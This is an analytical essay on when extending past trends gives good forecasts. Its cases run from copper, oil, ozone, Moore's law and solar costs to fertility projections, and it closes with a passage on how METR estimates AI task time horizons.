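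Suppose use would grow by 4 per cent a year at a constant price, but the price rises by 5 per cent a year. With a price elasticity of 0.1, use still grows by 3.5 per cent a year, but with an elasticity of 0.6 it grows by only 1 per cent. The elasticity is usually much higher over ten years than over one, since people whose cars use a lot of petrol can't cut their use much until they replace them.

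Optical fibre's replacement of copper is a popular example of substitution. A forecaster in 1970 who multiplied the expected number of telephone calls by the copper needed for each might have predicted a severe shortage. But engineers learned to send calls through glass fibre as pulses of light. The first fibre cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, roughly ten times as many as the copper cable of 1983.

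The switch from copper to fibre is a weaker example than it looks. Telephone companies wanted fibre mainly for its capacity, so the price of copper was at most a minor reason for the switch. Copper use also kept growing. The world produced 14.8 million tonnes of refined copper in 2000, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Economic data*, and used 26.5 million tonnes in 2023, according to Fastmarkets' *Six key trends in the copper market*, which implies growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. Telephone companies are now selling their old cables for scrap, and Benton Institute's *Telecommunications companies forecast to reap $10 billion windfall from recycled copper* puts their likely income at more than $10 billion over 15 years. At $10,000 a tonne, $10 billion would be a million tonnes, or about two weeks of world demand.

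Other substitutes have also made little difference so far. DMM Advisory Group (2021) estimated that copper lost a net 0.8 per cent of its total use to other materials in 2018. The price then roughly doubled between March 2020 and February 2021, but Chile's copper agency told Mining Weekly (*Copper's spike brings back supercycle-era fears of substitution*, 2021) that it saw no change yet in the rate of substitution. Builders would need to expect alternatives to stay cheaper for much longer before they changed their supply chains. Supply also responds slowly, since a new copper mine takes about 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency.

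The oil crises of the 1970s show a much stronger response to prices. The price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel in 1973 to about $12 in 1974 and more than $30 in 1980. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that American energy use grew by 52 per cent in the 1960s and was 76 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) in 1980. If it had grown by 52 per cent again in the 1970s, it would have reached 101 quads.

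Part of the difference came from slower economic growth, but Americans also used 16 per cent less energy per dollar of output in 1980 than in 1970. Prices were not the only cause, because fuel-economy rules for cars also helped. High prices also paid for drilling in Alaska and the North Sea, and in 1986 the oil price fell by about half.

Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, reviewed old energy forecasts and found that forecasters had not anticipated how far households and businesses would cut their energy use. The Department of the Interior made the last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo by simply projecting past trends. It predicted that the United States would use 192 quads of energy in 2000, but the country used about 99.

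### A warning that changed policy

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but world production soon grew again because manufacturers found other uses for them.

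In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened the protocol twice, and rich countries stopped nearly all production of these chemicals by 1996.

In 2009, a team led by NASA scientists simulated what would have happened if production of these chemicals had instead kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. In 2022, a UN scientific panel expected actual ozone levels to return to their 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and about 2040 over most of the globe.

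People who were wrong can also claim that their warning prevented the disaster, as the Ehrlichs' supporters did about famine. For ozone, the dates support the claim, because the warning came first, then the controls, then the fall in production. Later measurements of CFC-11 are separate evidence that the chemists understood the cause. The amount in the air was falling as expected until about 2012, when the decline slowed. Researchers traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, where factories were using it illegally. After the authorities cracked down, the decline sped up again.

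The early forecasts were much less reliable about the size of the problem. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. The models had not predicted the Antarctic hole.

CFCs were also unusually easy for governments to restrict, because a few companies made most of the world's supply and could sell substitutes instead. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and emissions have kept rising despite decades of warnings. A forecaster can't assume that people will prevent what a warning predicts just because it is frightening.

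### A forecast that people worked to fulfil

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and forecast that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The chip industry adopted the forecast as a target.

A chip factory needs machines and materials from dozens of suppliers, which must start work on them years in advance. A supplier that is ready two years before the others earns nothing for being early, and one that is two years late loses its customers, so they all benefit from a common target date.

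From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps with such dates, and the roadmaps became international at the end of the decade. They covered about the next 15 years and listed how small the features on a chip should be in each generation and which problems engineers would have to solve first. Later editions marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

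The 1994 semiconductor roadmap scheduled chip features of 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for 1998, 180 for 2001 and 130 for 2004. Leading companies reached these sizes in about 1997, 1999 and 2001. They had reason to hurry because their rivals had the same schedule and would try to beat it.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecast helped to fulfil itself. Moore's law was already more than 25 years old when the first roadmap appeared, and competition might have driven the companies just as hard without one. But the trend did depend on growing effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that a doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Anyone who extended the curve was therefore also assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that companies would keep hiring more researchers.

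The industry's coordinated planning kept one trend going, but it could not overcome every physical limit. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at 11.5 gigahertz, or 11.5 billion cycles a second, by 2010. Desktop processors that year ran at less than 4 gigahertz, because faster chips produced more heat than a computer could cheaply remove.

### Rebuilding the factory

In a typical American factory of the 1890s, a steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts.

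At first, factory owners who bought electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts that drove the machines. Then they tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. "Unit drive", with a motor on every machine, finally made the shafts unnecessary.

As Devine explains, the direct savings from electricity were tiny. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of total cost. Unit drive brought much larger benefits because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often gained 20 or 30 per cent in output with the same machines, workers and floor space. He relied on reports from manufacturers,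 who may have been more eager to describe successes than failures.

The table shows electric motors' share of the power that drove machinery, along with output per hour of work and output per unit of capital, both indexed to 100 in 1879. The figures come from Devine, except for the 1919 share, which is a rounded estimate.

| Year | Electric share | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
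| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric power spread fairly steadily, but productivity did not grow steadily with it. If output per hour had kept growing as it did from 1899 to 1919, it would have reached about 211 in 1929, but it actually reached 322. A forecaster who knew exactly how many motors factories would install could still have missed this, because the gains depended on how owners used the motors.

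David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to argue that computers might also take decades to visibly raise productivity. He gave several reasons for the long delay. The old factories still worked, so it made no sense to scrap them. Many owners added motors to existing shafts and ended up with more equipment for the same output. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new buildings, mostly by building them. Electricity from power companies also didn't become cheaper until the mid-1910s.

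The table partly supports this account. Output per unit of capital fell from 1899 to 1919, as one would expect if factories were paying for two systems at once. But it had already fallen 30 per cent in the previous twenty years, when there were hardly any electric motors, so something else must have been lowering it too.

Manufacturing productivity, this time measured against all inputs together, grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. According to an online summary of his article *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David statistically linked about half of that acceleration to electric motors. That leaves the other half unexplained, and industries that bought many motors may also have been modernising in other ways. David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally.

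### Amara's law

Electrification fits a claim by Roy Amara, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future, that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a June 2026 column, argues that people misjudge new technologies because they tend to look at the technology and ignore the economy around it. They expect too much at first because they forget about procurement, training and users' established routines, and too little later because they fail to imagine what thousands of firms will do once they have solved those problems. Digital music files, for example, were good enough to share on Napster in 1999, but turning music into a streaming business took another two decades of legal fights, new devices and licensing deals.

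This explanation is plausible, but a few well-chosen examples don't show that the pattern is general, and both halves of the law have counterexamples. Early forecasts for the personal computer and the mobile phone didn't overestimate them. Nuclear power fell short of expectations in the long run. In 1974, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have at least 3,600 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

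Selection also biases the evidence for the law. People remember electricity and the internet because they succeeded, and a technology that succeeds enormously will almost always have had early doubters. Technologies that faded away are evidence against the second half of the law, but fewer people write columns about them. A fair test would collect forecasts for many technologies before their outcomes were known, and score each forecast at dates fixed in advance. Without those dates, a defender of the law can always say that a disappointing technology is still in its short run.

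Amara's law is useful to forecasters as a reminder to ask what else has to change before a technology delivers its benefits. It doesn't give the length of the delay, and it is no reason to expect large benefits eventually.

### When a policy changes the rules

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general argument against the common practice of simulating a new policy with a model of how people behaved under past policies. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their expectations, and with them the relationships in the model.

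Lucas's best-known example was the Phillips curve. In many countries, years of higher inflation had also been years of lower unemployment, so it looked as if a government could buy more jobs by accepting higher prices. In Lucas's model, a business sees the price of its own product rise before it knows what other prices are doing. It produces more if it thinks its product has become relatively more valuable. Simplified, the relationship is:

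extra output = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here a is a positive number, which we can set to 1 for simplicity. Suppose inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects 2. An economist who plots the data will find that output is 1 per cent above normal when inflation is 3 per cent, and 2 per cent above normal when it is 4. Extending this line suggests that 6 per cent inflation would permanently raise output to 4 per cent above normal.

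If the government then aims for 6 per cent every year, people come to expect it. The difference between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. If inflation later returns to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, output falls 4 per cent below normal. The economist's line described the past well, but it stopped holding once the government based its policy on it.

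The American economy roughly followed this pattern. Between 1961 and 1969, inflation rose from 1 to 5.5 per cent while unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent. In 1975, inflation was 9 per cent and unemployment 8.5 per cent. The jump in oil prices would have raised inflation and hurt employment anyway, so this isn't a clean test, and economists still disagree about how much of the damage came from changed expectations.

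Lucas conceded that the big economic models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations when recent errors all went in the same direction, and behaviour usually changed slowly enough for them to keep up. But in his example of a sudden change, people who know that a tax increase is temporary keep spending almost as before and save less, so a model that treats the increase as permanent is wrong at once.

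His argument shows that a relationship may change under a new policy, but the change could be small. Someone who extends a trend across a major policy change should still be able to explain why people would keep behaving as they did before. The Department of the Interior's energy forecast, for instance, relied on habits that Americans had formed when oil was cheap.

### Assumptions past their date

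Forecasters can also be slow to notice that behaviour has already changed. Ascher's *Forecasting* (1978) examined fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Their accuracy depended mostly on core assumptions, such as how many children families would have or how fast the economy would grow, and a better method could not make up for wrong assumptions. Forecasts made closer to the target year tended to be more accurate, while elaborate models did little better than simple methods.

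Ascher called the worst form of this problem "assumption drag", meaning that forecasters keep using an assumption after evidence has contradicted it. In the United States, for example, the average number of children per woman peaked at about 3.7 in 1957 and had dropped to about 2.6 by 1967. That year, the Census Bureau published four projections that assumed long-run averages from 2.45 to 3.35. By 1976 the actual figure was below 1.8, lower than in any of the four projections.

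This happens because official data arrive late, and a change in the trend may turn out to be temporary. Forecasters also borrow assumptions from one another. An energy forecaster may use an economic forecast based on an old population projection and never find out how old the projection is.

Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) found something similar in forecasts of German economic growth. More than three-quarters of the variation in the squared forecast errors was associated with errors in assumptions about things like oil prices and world trade. But a financial crisis can upset trade and growth at the same time, so this doesn't mean the assumptions caused most of the error. When they set all the assumption errors to zero, the typical forecast error fell by about a quarter, from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points. Better assumptions would have helped, but less than Ascher's conclusion might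 suggest.

### Will society adapt?

A claim that people will change a trend, or already have, is worth little unless the forecaster specifies in advance who will act, what will prompt them, what they will do and how long it will take, and unless some result could show the claim was wrong. Otherwise, adaptation can be used to explain any outcome. An optimist can dismiss any warning by saying that society will adapt, and a pessimist whose disaster fails to arrive can say that society adapted because of the warning.

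Timing is usually the weakest part. Adaptation prevents the damage only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is hard to reverse.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland did not meet this condition, but India's farm policy in the 1960s did, because the government had ordered the new wheat before the harvests that the pessimists feared.

Fishermen had caught cod there for almost five centuries. In 1968, trawlers, most of them foreign, helped bring the catch of northern cod, the main stock, to about 800,000 tonnes. Ten years later it was under 140,000. Canada responded in 1977 by taking control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, and officials expected the stock to recover under Canadian management. Canadian companies then expanded their trawler fleets.

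Government scientists estimated the cod stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. This measure was misleading because trawlers with modern sonar could find the remaining shoals, so their catches stayed high while the total number of fish fell. In the mid-1980s, fishermen who used fixed traps near the shore complained that the cod were getting smaller and scarcer, but officials gave more weight to the trawler data.

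In 1989, scientists realised that they had badly overestimated Canada's northern cod stock and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government feared for jobs and allowed 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery for what was meant to be two years. By then the stock was down to a few per cent of its former size at most, though unusually cold water may have contributed to the decline. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government did not end the ban until 2024, when it set a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

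Higher prices would not have saved the cod. When copper becomes scarce, a mine owner can leave ore in the ground and sell it later for more. But a fisherman who leaves a cod in the sea may lose it to someone else, so a higher price mainly encourages fishermen to chase the last fish. Only an enforced limit on the total catch could have prevented this, and Canada set its limit too high.

After the cod fishery closed, Newfoundland's fishermen turned to crab and shrimp, and by the end of the 1990s their catch was worth more than before. But the new fishery needed fewer people, and the province lost about a tenth of its population in ten years. A forecaster who had predicted in 1985 that Newfoundland would adapt could claim to have been right about the value of the catch, but not about the cod or the fishing villages.

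## When has extending the trend been the better forecast?

Some trends have continued for decades after experts expected them to stop. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years, the rate Gordon Moore predicted in 1975, gives 77 billion in 2021. Apple's largest chip that year had 57 billion. The forecast is a third too high, which is a small error given that the number of transistors grew 25 million-fold. Part of that growth came from larger chips, since Apple's had more than thirty times the area of Intel's.

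One famous success proves little, because people remember the trends that lasted. Researchers have run a fairer test on the costs of many products, hiding the later part of each record and checking how well the earlier part predicts it. In these backtests, extending the trend works fairly well over about ten years for mass-produced technologies, and in energy it has been more accurate than experts' forecasts.

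### Moore's law and the experience curve

In its general form, Moore's law states that a technology's cost changes by the same percentage every year:

p = p₀·e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls.

The experience curve replaces time with production. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the industry has already built:

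p = B·x^(−w)

In this formula x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and w measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

The two laws give the same forecast if production grows exponentially. Suppose μ is −0.10 and cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.30 a year. Then w is 0.10/0.30, or one third. Cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 21 per cent.

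If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by subsidising purchases, whereas under Moore's law it could simply wait. Peacetime data rarely show which law is right, because low prices also raise sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) therefore studied American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the war rather than on price. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

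### Testing the laws on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production records spanning 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies and used them to test six formulas, including Moore's and Wright's laws. For each year in a record, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only and used it to forecast later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

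The square root of the forecast error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 for each extra year ahead. The same study's forecast from data up to 2009 put household solar power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and at 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two after 11 years and by a factor of five after 21.

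Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved the error ranges by changing the model. An ordinary fitted line assumes that a cost which strays from the trend will come back to it. They used a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up and the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

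To forecast τ years ahead, start from the latest cost and apply the average past change τ times. If the forecaster has estimated that average from m yearly changes, and K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is roughly

K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks. The second arises because the estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, and the mistake repeats every year.

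Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using only six years of cost data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version implied. Shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, and once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Longer records gave better forecasts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

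The main weakness of the test is its choice of technologies. It excluded 13 of the original 66, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 per cent a year in the data. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to exclude, so the results measure how reliable a trend is in a technology that keeps improving, but not how likely a technology is to keep improving. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals or metals, and many of their records stop by 1972.

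### One forecast with its error range

*How predictable is technological progress?* applies the method to solar modules, the panels without their wiring and installation. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The record contained 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, goes as follows:

1. The middle forecast is 0.82·e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15.
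2. The simple error term is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Allowing for shocks that run together raises it to 47.4.
3. Multiplying by K² gives 1.07, and the square root is 1.03. This is the typical error in the logarithm of the price.
4. Since e^1.03 is 2.8, there is about a two-in-three chance that the price will be within a factor of 2.8 of $0.15.

The same steps give the other rows of this table, in 2013 dollars per watt.

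| Year | Middle forecast | Two-in-three range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 | 0.19–1.28 |
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.06–1.28 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.42 | 0.02–1.18 |

In the forecast, the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 was about 5 per cent. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 money, although buyers in countries with high tariffs paid more. The export price was just inside the low end of the forecast's 95 per cent range, so a forecast that seemed bold in 2013 turned out to be cautious.

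### Models against experts

Jing Meng and three colleagues compared such models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They used forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies, made as much as ten years earlier. The experts had given ranges in formal surveys, and the models extended past cost trends using time or installed capacity.

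The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. Their middle forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's press release *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six, whose costs fell faster than the past trend. The researchers attribute this mainly to policies that expanded the whole sector. They also warn against concluding from six related technologies over one decade that models are generally better.

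Still, the experts' narrow ranges are consistent with other evidence of overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. Fear of ridicule may partly explain their pessimism about solar. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that an expert who predicts an 80 per cent fall in costs over ten years risks being laughed out of the room, even though solar costs had fallen by that much.

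Experts have also been too optimistic about cost. Farmer and Lafond report that cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Anyone who extended the trends would have expected solar to get cheaper and nuclear power to get more expensive.

### The flat lines in the solar forecasts

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* includes scenarios for new solar capacity. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plotted successive editions against actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, his chart shows that each edition raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then showed yearly installations staying roughly flat. Actual installations kept climbing.

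Other forecasters also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) a year through 2024. The table also includes an older IEA figure for all renewables from pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*, and a scenario from TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The newest forecast comes from Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026). The figures for capacity actually added in 2024 and 2025 come from PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* and pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

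| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 GW of solar in total by 2030 | The world passed this in 2016 |
| IEA, 2010s | 144 GW of new renewables a year through 2040 | 800 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW of new solar a year through 2024 | 553 GW in 2024 |
| IEA, 2025 | About 540 GW of new solar a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| IEA, 2026 | About 600 GW of new solar a year, 2026–31 | Not yet known |

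The IEA can answer that most of these are scenarios under stated policies, not forecasts, which is true of the *Outlook*. But when one government subsidizes solar, others are likely to follow, and a scenario that leaves this out will almost always be too low. The agency's shorter-term reports, which it does present as forecasts, have also been too low for solar.

Extending the exponential trend in solar installations was also inaccurate. The world installed about 1.4 GW of solar in 2005 and 50 GW in 2015. Growth by the same factor over the next decade would have meant nearly 1,800 GW in 2025, three times the actual figure. A forecast that installations would stay at 50 GW would have been too low by a factor of twelve. Extending the trend was the better forecast, but a utility that had planned its grid around it would have overbuilt.

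Farmer and Lafond made a larger mistake of this kind. Alongside their careful cost forecast, they extended the growth of solar output and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2025 it supplied a little over 8 per cent of electricity, or about 2 per cent of all the energy people use. They said they had not tested the method on output. They contrasted their figure with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar supplied 16 per cent of electricity by 2050, and solar had already reached about half that share in 2025.

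The IEA's latest flat forecast may turn out to be correct. China installed nearly 370 GW of the 2025 total, and developers there rushed to finish projects before the government replaced fixed prices with auctions, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). Installations slowed in the second half of the year. But one success would be weak evidence for the IEA's method, because a forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right.

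An S-curve is the natural compromise between a flat line and an exponential, but its ceiling is hard to estimate early. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, try to solve this using the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They find that the curves have similar shapes, and in backtests their forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its eventual spread. But they tested only technologies that did spread, and a forecaster can't be sure early on that a technology will. Their 90 per cent range for solar output in 2050 is also wide, from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 2,800 in 2025.

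### Fertility that didn't level off

The UN made a similar error about births. For decades, its main projection assumed that fertility in developing countries would fall to about 2.1 children per woman, enough to replace the parents, and stay there. In 2002 the UN lowered this floor to 1.85. Where fertility was already below the floor, the UN usually expected it to stop falling and recover a little.

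In 2019, the UN projected that China's fertility rate would hold at about 1.7 births per woman and that its population would grow until about 2031. But the population began to shrink in 2022, and fertility fell to about 1.0 by 2023. In the same projections, the UN expected South Korea's rate to be about 1.1 in the early 2020s. The actual rate in 2023 was 0.72, and South Korean women had about 230,000 babies that year, compared with the roughly 350,000 the UN had expected.

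For South Korea, a straight line would have done better than the UN's forecast for a while. Fertility there fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.92 in 2019, or by 0.08 a year. Extending that decline gives 0.60 for 2023, which is 0.12 too low, while the UN's forecast was nearly 0.4 too high. But fertility then rose to about 0.8 in 2025, so by then the line, which gives 0.44 for that year and reaches zero in 2031, was the worse forecast.

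The UN expected fertility in parts of Africa to fall faster than it did. In 2008 it projected 289 million Nigerians by 2050, and in 2012 it raised this to 440 million, mainly because women were still having more children than it had assumed. It has since lowered the figure to about 360 million. In both Nigeria and South Korea, the UN expected fertility to follow the usual path more closely than it did.

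### How a trend outlives its driver

Critics who predict the end of a trend are often right that the current method is nearing its limit, but a new method can continue the trend. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that chipmakers could use light to print features much smaller than a micrometre, which the lamps and lenses of the time could not do. Chipmakers then switched to lasers with shorter wavelengths, put water between the lens and the chip, and printed a single layer in several passes. From about 2019 they used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

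Solar power went through something similar. Early manufacturers relied heavily on leftover silicon from the chip industry. In the mid-2000s they needed more than the chipmakers could spare, so the price of refined silicon rose more than tenfold and module prices stopped falling. Then companies built plants to refine silicon specifically for solar, and within a few years modules were cheaper than ever. Subsidies in Germany, Spain and Italy paid for much of the early growth in demand, and when those countries cut them, China, Japan and the United States bought more.

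In both cases the obstacle was easier to see than the way around it. Everyone in an industry knows the limits of the current method, while its replacement may be an unproven idea in another laboratory. Customers want cheap computing or cheap electricity and hardly care how manufacturers achieve it. As long as they keep paying, many groups will look for a replacement, and a critic who says the trend will end would have to know that all of them will fail.

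This is a good reason to give a trend some weight even when its driver is weakening, but the replacement can come late or never. Clock speeds stalled even though faster processors, unlike faster planes, had plenty of buyers. Chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip instead, which did little for a programmer who needed one long calculation to finish sooner.

### Which fields forecast well

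In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright scored the list using an expert panel's judgements. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, but every other field scored below 50 per cent.

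Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers and two-way pocket phones. They also expected artificial moons to light up large areas at night, some control over the weather, and human hibernation for months or years. Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to steady, long-lasting trends in computer components. A forecaster who expected chips to keep getting cheaper could infer that computers would one day be cheap enough for homes, but there was no comparable trend from which to predict hibernation.

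The comparison is limited because the panel had to judge vague forecasts in hindsight. A prediction that computers will do more of something is also easier to fulfil than a prediction of an artificial moon. And computing was the field with the fastest progress in the period, so a list from 1900 might have made some other field look predictable.

Statistical forecasts for chips have also done well over short periods. Tsai and colleagues describe a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later data fell inside its predicted ranges.

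### When trends have held

Trends have been most reliable when many small improvements add up. If a single project has an even chance of cutting costs by 20 per cent this year or not at all, a forecast of the average cut, 10 per cent, will be wrong by 10 percentage points either way. If a hundred independent projects each have an even chance of cutting costs by 0.2 percentage points, the average is the same, but the result will usually be between 9 and 11 per cent. Solar modules resemble the second case, since factories make them in huge numbers and can try a change on one production line. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so its designers get few chances to learn. Real projects are not fully independent, though, since a silicon shortage can affect every factory at once.

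Funding also has to continue, although researchers disagree about how much it matters. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that the pace of improvement depends partly, and perhaps largely, on how a technology's parts interact rather than on spending. This could explain why yearly improvement ranges from 3 to 65 per cent across the 28 kinds of technology in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). But the argument is about why some technologies improve faster than others. It doesn't show that any of them would keep improving without funding, and chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

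A forecaster using an experience curve has to predict production before predicting cost, which makes the need for continued growth explicit. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass launched each year keeps growing by 13.3 per cent, the average since 2010. The study starts from 2010 because costs began to fall faster with experience around then, so a forecaster who had used the older curve would have been too pessimistic.

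The measure also has to describe the same product over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 2020 as in 1980, but televisions changed so much that, as Farmer and Lafond point out, a falling price per set misses most of the improvement. Even for electricity, the cost of a newer coal plant includes filters that older plants did not have. Forecasters must also decide what to count as experience. For electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, *The structure of technological learning* finds that different reasonable assumptions about whether experience with one design or in one country lowers costs for others lead to quite different forecasts, even at the same learning rate.

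Finally, the forecast should not cover many more years than the data behind it. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, future shocks contribute τ to the error and the forecaster's mistake about the slope contributes τ²/m, so the mistake about the slope matters more once τ exceeds m. With 33 years of solar prices, this happens after 33 years, but with the six years of data in most of their backtests, it happens after five.

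## How far can trends in AI capability be extended?

Solar power has a stable unit, the kilowatt-hour, and decades of price data, whereas AI capability has no agreed unit. The best-known AI trend, METR's series of time horizons, goes back only to 2019. People who extended that series have so far forecast more accurately than those who expected it to level off. But its growth rate has changed, and forecasts based on different periods differ more than twentyfold after two years. The trend can therefore be extended with fair accuracy for the next year or so, but forecasts beyond that are poor.

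### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR sets people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each answer right or wrong. The estimate then takes three steps:

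1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the time.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve to that model's results: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon.

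On a task that takes a person exactly h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. On a 24-hour task, its predicted chance of success is 40 per cent.

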